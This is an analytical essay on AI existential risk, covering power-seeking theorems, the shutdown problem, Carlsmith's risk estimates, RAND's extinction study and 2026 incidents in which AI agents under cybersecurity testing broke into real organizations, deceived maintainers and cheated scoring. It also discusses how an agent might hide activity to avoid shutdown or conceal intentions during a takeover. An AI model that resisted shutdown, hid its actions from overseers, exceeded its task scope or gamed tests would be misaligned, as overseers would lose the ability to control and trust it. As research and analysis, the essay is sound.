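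He also objects to the counting itself. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a region called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave once it enters, but where it can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the three rooms remain, a patient agent might end up in any of twelve places. With independent random rewards, the best of them is in Dreamland nine times out of twelve. By the same reasoning that had the agent avoiding shutdown three times out of four, it now chooses Dreamland three times out of four.

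Defenders of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but then engineers could easily make agents harmless, and the threat would not be very durable. More plausibly, they could say that a sophisticated agent would regard the nine states as nearly the same and not be fooled. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to that answer, but it gives up the assumption behind the count. If all nine dream states have the same reward, they amount to one state, and the probability that Dreamland is best falls from 3/4 to 1/4. If the three rooms are also alike to the agent, it rises to 1/2. So the result depends on which differences the agent cares about, and therefore on its goals.

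Even a correct count wouldn't show which goals a real agent has. Thorstad imagines choosing among four ways to treat an old lady: helping her across the street, which he values at 1, robbing her (−100), blackmailing her (−150) or murdering her (−500). There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four actions, and in 18 of them a crime comes out best. That doesn't give Thorstad a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because his genes and upbringing didn't set his values at random. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making him any more dangerous.

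The same holds for AI systems, to the extent that training steers them towards some goals and away from others. Turner and his colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage a bad kind of power-seeking. If it is hard, the reason must lie in facts about training, which their model leaves out.

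### What agents would give up for power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers agents with random desires and finds less convergence than Bostrom had claimed. He concludes that random desires make some choices more likely than others, including those that leave more options open, but don't guarantee any of them. Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts this bias would lead an agent to disempower humanity. Doing so could close off options, for example by leaving fewer others to interact with, and an agent biased towards keeping options open need not do everything it can to keep them open.

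*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why an AI might resist human override, replies that the argument does not always have to assume random desires. If a goal requires an agent to keep running until Friday, then shutting it down on Wednesday sets the goal back, whatever other agents might want. This seems right, but it shows only that the agent has some reason to resist, and the agent may have a much stronger reason to comply. The paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to make a prediction.

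Tarsney comes closer to vindicating Bostrom. He considers agents that maximize expected utility and whose goals we know almost nothing about. In his simplest sense of power, an agent gains power if it can still bring about everything it could before, and something else as well. An agent picked at random is more likely to choose the position with more power in this sense than the one with less. If the new position improves its options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose that position, and will even accept a small risk of something it dislikes to get there. Survival usually counts as a gain in power too, because a surviving agent could get roughly the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, but also has other options.

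Most real choices are less clear-cut, because they open some options and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and hates the fourth should rule out the fourth, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes, whereas raising the probability of one it likes would give it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants one particular outcome and doesn't care about the rest should raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict what both agents will do. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can make such predictions for every possible mix of goals.

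The exception is absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better than that for an agent that maximizes expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Even so, the agent might not try to get it. Say that absolute power is worth 1 to an agent, that it expects 0.9 if it carries on with its work, and that a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. It should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 90%. An agent that expects only 0.2 from carrying on should try at anything above 20%. (The numbers are mine to the extent that Tarsney gives none, but he makes the same qualification in words.)

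Power-seeking is therefore closest to being the default for a system that has a good chance of near-absolute power and little to lose. Today, even the most powerful people have many rivals and cannot hope for near-absolute power. Tarsney thinks that in a world like this, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what AI agents will do. Gaining power also does not always mean taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. One person's power starts to limit another's once they want different toppings and stop giving way.

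Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophe deserves. But he notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Thorstad asks for evidence that power-seeking is likely, but someone deciding whether to build the agent might reasonably want evidence that it is unlikely.

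### When somebody wants to switch the agent off

Many people's first response is that we can switch off a misbehaving machine. The standard reply, which applies instrumental convergence to survival, is that staying on helps with most goals, so agents will try to stay on and will therefore resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds two gaps in this reply.

The argument that having goals leads an AI system to seek power treats each goal in isolation, but an agent may have several. An agent that wants to finish a report and also wants to respect its user's wishes has a reason to keep running and a reason to stop when the user asks. To predict what it will do, one would have to know what else it wants, how much it wants each thing, and how it settles conflicts between them.

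The usefulness of staying on also doesn't show that an agent would resist shutdown in the situations that matter here. Resistance contributes to existential catastrophe only if it happens when the agent would cause one by staying on. But a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have. For example, a delivery agent that wants satisfied customers would fail if everyone were dead. To conclude that an agent would resist even then, we have to assume that it doesn't value human welfare or preferences, or that it values something else more. An agent that wants only paperclips would fit, but this is a strong assumption about an agent's goals, and it doesn't follow from the usefulness of staying on.

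Thornley has tried to make the problem precise with a theorem about an agent that can influence its own shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutdown at 4, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. Leaving it alone is worth 7 on average. If the agent can cut the chance to 10%, prevention is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.4, so it tries to prevent the press. If the values were reversed, it would try to get itself shut down. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between what happens after a press and what happens without one.

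One of those conditions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad suggests that preferences can work differently. When his dog picks something up on a walk, it would rather eat it, but when he asks the dog to drop it, the dog's preference changes and it does so. An AI agent with preferences of this kind could want to continue its work and still stop when told to.

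That would deal with disobedience, but not with every way of avoiding shutdown. An agent that would obey a shutdown request might still try to avoid receiving one, for instance by hiding what it is doing, just as a dog that always drops things on request may learn to eat them where its owner can't see. So engineers would have to train the agent both to obey requests and not to interfere with them.

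### Where bad goals might come from

Thorstad calls the main informal case for catastrophic power-seeking "the argument from misalignment." Its premises are that people will deploy many misaligned agents and that misaligned agents will tend to seek power on a catastrophic scale. Joe Carlsmith's longer argument for existential risk includes a version of it.

Misalignment comes in degrees, and some of it is almost inevitable. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't take over the world to make them drink more. The argument requires much worse misalignment, such as an agent that cares very little whether humanity keeps control of its future, or one that values something else enough to accept the loss of that control.

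Such goals could arise because developers can't write down everything people value, so they reward something that is easier to measure. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines people telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living human several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

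Goals can also generalize badly even if the reward was right. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys themselves. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as it could where they were plentiful, then destroyed the forest in places that had fewer. Both agents had done well in training, so their developers had little warning. Such a problem is even harder to spot in a large model, because nobody can fully determine its goals from its inner workings, and a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason not to reveal it.

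Thorstad grants that systems will have faults like these, but he doubts that the faults will be as severe as the argument requires. The key collector was a simple system trained only on its game. A language model is trained on text about nearly everything people do and can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and replied that its purpose was to end suffering and save lives. It interpreted the instruction as a sensible person would, even though he had worded it as badly as Russell's.

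This is good evidence against the worry that AI systems will follow every instruction literally, with lethal results. But an agent can understand a value without acting on it. Yudkowsky usually makes the comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and biologists understand this, yet they still use contraception. A superintelligence could likewise understand what its makers wanted from it and have no motivation to do it.

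GPT-4o's answer can't show whether the model cares about people or only knows what to say, because either kind of model could give the same answer. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also raise a problem for Thorstad's reply. If Newport is right that they ran on a model with its refusals removed, that model could presumably still have explained why breaking into other people's computers is wrong, since removing its refusals didn't require removing its knowledge of ethics.

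The comparison with evolution has weaknesses too. Developers can inspect a model, notice that it is developing the wrong motivations and retrain it, which natural selection could not do with the first humans. They also reward models for how they behave as well as for what they know. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith (2025) argues that even AIs with alien motivations can follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. An AI agent might not need human values to stop when someone tells it to.

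How reassuring this is depends largely on how well good behaviour carries over from training to situations that developers can't safely stage. Developers can give an agent thousands of chances to cheat on a software test, but not a real chance to take over the world, and a capable system might notice if the chance is fake. Tarsney similarly says that developers will find it hard to be very confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have trained a tendency out of it.

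### Does a drive for dominance need evolution?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that people who fear power-seeking AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans evolved through natural selection, which is a competition, so their intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals. In his view, intelligence itself doesn't produce that desire, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A reader discussing *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes the phrase and replies that Pinker hasn't understood the other side's argument.

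In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined to debate on stage but repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximizer that uses human bodies as raw material. Alexander begins his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), by arguing that each generation of GPT has been more intelligent than the one before, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level. Pinker could accept this and still ask why a more intelligent system would want power.

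*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) attributes to Alexander the view that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. Hollis Robbins's piece is a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, and its narrator grants the point for the sake of argument, then insists that a machine wants nothing. If Alexander is right, it doesn't matter much that no sensible engineer would add a desire for dominance, because training can produce goals that engineers didn't intend, as it did when the key collector learned to pursue keys.

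The AI in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, has no evident desire to dominate. As Pinker (2026) recounts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills the remaining humans when it finds them "too much of an impediment". Pinker's point about evolution counts against stories in which a machine enjoys ruling, but this machine seeks power only as a means. However, the story needs an AI that places very little value on human life, and the fact that power is useful doesn't explain how the AI came to be like that.

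Language models also blur Pinker's contrast between evolved minds and designed ones. They learn from text written by humans, whose minds evolved, and much of that text is about rivalry, revenge and gaining status. A model can pick up an ambitious person's habits from this text without having evolved through competition for mates.

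## What else must be true before AI agents cause extinction?

Even if some AI agents seek power, they might not get much of it, and if they did, they might not kill anybody. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the path from building such agents to an existential catastrophe into six premises and estimated how likely each was.

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. And they understand fairly accurately what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". Planning makes them agents, while the other two properties are matters of ability and knowledge.

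All six premises are about what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
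| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Only the first two premises concern whether people will have the means and the motive to build highly agentic AI systems. The other four concern what goes wrong with such systems. If the first two are true, Carlsmith's 2021 estimates for the other four put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. So Carlsmith thought that even a world with the means and the motive to build these systems would probably avoid this kind of catastrophe.

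Because the result is a product, doubling the probability of one premise doubles the result. Someone who puts the third premise at 80% gets 10.3%, and someone who puts it at 10% gets 1.3%, while agreeing with Carlsmith on everything else. Moderate disagreements about several premises can also change the result a lot. Someone who considers the first two premises certain, keeps 95% for the last, and puts each of the three in between at 40% gets 6%. At 60% each the result is 21%, and at 70% it is 33%. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Alexander may not have reasoned this way, but a person can reach such numbers without thinking any of the three middle premises nearly certain.

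In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Greater confidence that agents are coming could hardly explain the whole increase, because even with the first two premises at 100%, the product is only 9.9%. (In 2021 he had also considered adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises.) He had presumably become more worried about at least one of the later premises.

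Carlsmith admits that these numbers are rough. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly "depending on my mood", and using low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Splitting an argument into steps can also bias the total, since people hesitate to call anything nearly certain and each extra step therefore tends to pull the total down. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple stage fallacy. To guard against it, Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in six. A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false, for instance if somebody built an APS system out of scientific curiosity.

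The sixth premise is about disempowerment, so Carlsmith's 5% is not a probability of extinction. To estimate that from his figures, we would have to replace that premise's probability with the chance that a disempowered humanity dies out. If that chance is 50%, the result is 2.7%.

### From a disaster to a loss of control

An AI disaster could be far worse than Carlsmith's fourth premise requires and still leave people in control of their future. The premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and the American government remained in control.

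An agent that tried to gain power would face opponents with tools of their own, including AI systems that do what people want. An agent better at hacking than any individual might still fail to defeat a bank's security team. Some things it would need, such as chip factories, cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a "better than human" agent could do anything physics allows.

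Failed attempts would make people more cautious. After a bad enough incident, companies might recall their products and governments might ban whole classes of AI systems, even if that had seemed unthinkable a year earlier. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

But he doesn't think warnings would be enough. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies that nobody catches. More capable systems are also better at predicting which behaviour people will notice, so the incidents could become rarer while the underlying problem remained. And some developers might see the danger and carry on. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about it in the 1980s, yet emissions still haven't stopped.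 Power-seeking agents would add a further difficulty because, unlike pollution or nuclear fallout, they would be trying to spread.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the contest as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Nobody has a unit for either quantity, but the formula shows why it is a mistake, though a common one, to judge whether control is failing from the speed of AI progress alone. We also need to know how much control there was to begin with. Suppose AI capabilities rise from 10 to 14 while control rises from 20 to 22. Capabilities minus control has risen from −10 to −8, but control is still ahead. If capabilities had started at 20 and control at 10, and both had risen equally fast, the gap would have stayed the same and people would have been in trouble all along.

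Humans could lose control even if no single AI defeated everybody else. Chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them, even though no single human rules the world. Carlsmith therefore counts it as disempowerment if many AI systems with different goals compete and bargain among themselves and leave people out.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even a full account of a worldwide disaster would not explain why nobody stops it or why the initial survivors also die.

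A study published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, examined whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, leaving aside whether one would try. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered to be wiped out.

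The team examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change, and found nuclear war the least likely to cause extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions couldn't reach everybody, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Such a war would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but the team expected some people to survive and possibly rebuild.

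The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that an AI would also have to reach the communities that would isolate themselves. The team found that speeding up ordinary warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But it did not rule out that an AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable with much stronger greenhouse gases, if it could get them produced on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

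Extinction would be "very hard" to bring about, in Vermeer's words, but not impossible. This is less reassuring than the starting hypothesis, because two of the three routes to extinction were not ruled out.

Vermeer illustrates the difficulty of causing extinction with a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people. It would still leave more than 800,000 alive out of a world population of over eight billion. He thinks a few thousand survivors could be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 4,000, a 200th as many, a pathogen would have to kill 99.99995% of people.

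The calculation is a little too optimistic if the survivors are spread evenly. A town of 50,000 would have five survivors, without a working hospital or power supply, and they might never meet the five in the next town. But survivors would be clustered if whole islands escaped infection. A few thousand healthy people who already live together and grow their own food would have much better prospects than the same number picked at random across a continent.

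Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. It would have to adopt the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

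An AI that lacked any one of these would fail, the team concluded. But it also thought that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. (Vermeer still opposes shutting AI development down.)

The fourth condition gives people some protection for now. Humans run the power stations and repair the data centres, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. If instrumental convergence leads an AI to value its own survival, it also gives the AI a reason to keep those workers alive. That reason would disappear once robots could do all the necessary work, including making more robots.

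The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, objects to the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It sees no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to the three methods the researchers thought of. It also thinks the study set the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control by force without killing most people, and would then have as long as it liked to kill the rest. As an example of such a takeover, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants.

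This is a good reason not to treat a direct attack on everyone as the only route to extinction. But conquest was harder than the example suggests, since Germany had also invaded with an army, and the Dutch surrendered because they expected most of the population to live. People who believed that the invader meant to exterminate them would have had much less reason to give up. An AI could try to hide its intentions, but then the third condition would apply again. And after a successful takeover, it would still need a reason to kill the people it controlled.

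### Dying as a side effect

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks that people who predict extinction have not adequately explained how AI would cause it. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to the television appearances Coxon made after leaving Anthropic. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, but he doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. Even if they were both superintelligent and hostile, he writes, somebody would still have to explain how this leads to human extinction. He has "never, ever" seen anyone in Coxon's camp do so with sophistication. He thinks they underestimate people and know nothing about how wars work.

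The best attempt he knows of is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he finds its account of how humanity dies weak and unconvincing. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another critical review, summarizes the book's explicit argument in three claims: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed.

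Soares argues that AIs could cause extinction without being hostile to people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." According to Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, the book predicts that an AI that has broken free would consume the Earth's resources to power itself, ending all organic life.

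Machines could cause extinction through waste heat without anyone intending it, even if they were only calculating digits of pi. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an economy run by machines started at 20 terawatts and doubled its energy use every year, with all the energy coming from nuclear reactors, it would give off about 10,000 terawatts after nine years. That would warm the planet several times as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After 13 years it would give off more heat than the Earth absorbs from the sun, and nobody would survive.

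If something like this is possible, RAND's first condition is too strict. An AI wouldn't need to aim for extinction. It would only need to have an objective that requires vast resources and to care too little about people to stop. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may well be true, since they all involve attacks or deliberate sabotage, but it doesn't show that an AI could only cause extinction on purpose.

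But dropping the first condition makes the second and fourth much harder to meet. A deliberate attack might need only a few dangerous facilities, while a machine economy that overheats the planet needs mines, reactors and factories everywhere, all running without people. People would notice, so the AI would have to make itself impossible to stop before the damage became obvious, and at some point it would probably have to fight or deceive them. Killing people could then become an objective after all, as a means to its other goals.

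As Pinker recounts the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI gives people cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a stock market at 20 times today's value before it kills those who are in its way. It then sends drones after the few who survive in bunkers and submarines. The killing is deliberate, though it serves another goal, and hunting down the survivors is a separate step. An AI that killed people only to make room for its factories might leave a village on a remote island alone. For the villagers to die too, either the AI must see them as a future threat or its industry must eventually make the island uninhabitable.

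If an AI doesn't care about people, they can't rely much on it leaving them alone because space is large, or keeping them as trading partners. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*' *Resources for Chapter 5* lists both hopes among those the book addresses. The universe has plenty of other matter, but the AI would start on Earth and need Earth's resources to reach the rest. Trade would protect people only as long as they could offer something worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. However, an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them, because it would give up very little in the long run by leaving them one planet. The argument that people would die as a side effect therefore holds only if the AI is almost completely indifferent to them.

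Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how extinction would happen. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes extinction as the one "easy call" in a future otherwise hard to foresee. In their view, people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current understanding.

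You can predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without foreseeing a single move, so Marcus can't refute Yudkowsky and Soares just by finding holes in their story. But the grandmaster also starts with a full set of pieces, and with only a king and two pawns would lose to an ordinary club player. An AI in a data centre starts in a similarly weak position, because people own the buildings and control the electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people are likely to give AI systems control of money, factories and weapons. That forecast is plausible, but it is about human decisions as much as machine intelligence.

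The RAND study supplies some of what Marcus asks for, though it came from sceptics. It outlines possible ways for an AI to kill everyone and lists what the AI would need. A superintelligence might find other ways, but we can't conclude that one of them would work against the last few thousand people just because we couldn't foresee its methods.

### Catastrophe without an AI agent

Carlsmith's total leaves out disasters in which people use AI to do terrible things. These don't require the AI to have much agency. Suppose a system can find the best solution to almost any problem, from designing a factory to breaking into a computer network, but doesn't make long-term plans or work out what power would be useful for. People who want to seize a country could choose the targets, decide when to act and when to lie low, and give the system one task at a time. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged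 Iran's nuclear centrifuges, was a sophisticated weapon with no goals of its own, and people spent years planning how to use it.

Having people in place of the program that runs Newport's loop makes a practical difference, even if we could describe the group and its system together as one agent. People need sleep and can direct only so many operations at once. Police can arrest them, and one of them may have second thoughts and talk.

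People who plot to seize power with AI usually want to live, and a dictator needs subjects or at least a staff. The most likely result of such a plot is therefore that a few people permanently disempower everyone else. That would be an existential catastrophe, but the plotters would survive it. Extinction would require people who want everyone dead, including themselves, or who make a terrible mistake. Even then, RAND's fourth condition would still be an obstacle. If a tool AI does nothing without instructions, it stops when its users die, and nobody goes after the remaining survivors, whereas an agent could continue. Agency may therefore matter more for killing the last few thousand people than for causing the initial disaster.

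*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, assumes that AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, arrives by 2070. It estimates about a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI, and about a 12% chance of one from any AGI-related cause. Carlsmith's 2021 figures give a 7.9% chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe if his first premise is true. On the contest entry's estimates, perfectly solving the problem of runaway agents would remove only half of the danger. These estimates are guesses, but people who consider only rogue agents could be overlooking a risk of similar size from other AGI-related causes.

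The remaining routes require neither a rogue agent nor a person who intends harm. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive risk, the usual picture of a superintelligence causing one overwhelming event, with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms that people normally discuss as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold. Similarly, a lake can absorb fertilizer from nearby farms for decades and look healthy, then fill with algae within a few summers.

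Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be a decisive moment, "the point where we failed." The two views may be closer than they sound, because if there is a threshold, society crosses it at some moment, even if nobody notices at the time. Kasirzadeh adds that preventing the final event could be the wrong aim if earlier harms have already left society unable to cope.

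Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that problems such as disinformation and a growing concentration of wealth and power make each other worse, so their combined harm might exceed the sum of their separate harms. Suppose a few AI companies become so rich that voters want to break them up. If the same companies' systems also supply most of the news, voters may never agree on what has happened, and the companies grow richer still. A society that could manage either problem alone might fail to manage both at once.

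Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes an earlier version of slow catastrophe. Machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure, but much of what they care about is hard to measure. An AI system told to minimize a hospital's waiting times might learn to discourage people from coming, which would shorten waits without making patients healthier. If the same thing happened in schools, courts and governments, every measured result could improve while people gradually lost control of society's direction. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and it does not require AI systems to seek influence for themselves. He also describes a "bang", in which training produces systems that do try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

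These slow routes lead more easily to disempowerment or collapse than to extinction. Disinformation doesn't kill people on remote islands, and a country with corrupt courts can still grow food. But *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which AI technology leads to humanity's extinction although no single human or machine is the cause. For example, automated mines, factories and shipping companies might increasingly trade with each other, with no goal of harming anyone, only of keeping up with their competitors. Machines don't need food or clean air, so a company that protected farmland and the air would have higher costs than one that didn't. Over many years, the economy could use up what people need to live.

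Every company in this story might run on highly agentic AI, so the story doesn't show that agency is irrelevant. But checking each agent for a desire to take over could miss the danger, because no agent would have one. People would also have decades to pass laws, refuse to buy, or unplug the machines. They would go extinct only if they lost the power to do these things, or failed to use it, long before the air became unbreathable.

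## What have real AI agents done so far?

Until 2026, most of the evidence about misbehaving AI agents came from games and staged experiments, like the one with the keys and chests. On July 21 of that year, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organizations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August it discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic now counts seven runs in all, by four models, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

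Meta also confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a test, according to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Until then, Google had been one of the only AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

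The known harm was small. OpenAI's agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and one Claude model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Google said Gemini had caused no damage.

In July, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and an agent overstepped in 10 of those runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did not in their combined 44.

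These fractions are less informative than they look, because the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and used things an earlier one had left for them, and most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

### Persistent agents or faulty tests?

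People who expect agents to seek power can say they predicted this. AISI's agent kept looking for ways to solve a hard problem, and some of the ways it found involved lying to people, though nobody had told it to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope, but AISI reports that agents also went beyond that scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

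OpenAI's agents were similarly stubborn. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. Most of these agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject it, so they carried on for days and gained nothing.

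Some of the agents also stopped focusing on their own task and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the whole group. Of all the incidents, this comes closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom described. But other agents came across the same effort, called it unethical and declined to join. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test was scored, and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

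The rival explanation is that the tests were badly set up. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached outside organizations during tests with the same contractor, Irregular, which had left an internet connection open. Claude's task was to break into a computer, and it had been told that it had no internet access and that everything around it was a simulation. A locksmith isn't a burglar if his employer asks him to break into a mock-up flat and sends him to a real one by mistake. Google takes this view of its own case. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped after working out that the companies were real, and that Google doesn't consider the behaviour misalignment.

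In July Anthropic took much the same view, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind. Claude had often written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite signs that it wasn't, and Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

The main evidence for the new view comes from rerunning the models. Anthropic edited the record of Mythos 5's run to make clearer that the surroundings were real, then let the model continue from there. Mythos 5 became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it did much the same things and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were given the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning"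 and "recklessness".

In July Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model had identified its target as real and stopped the attack on its own. But when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the real target may have been spared by chance.

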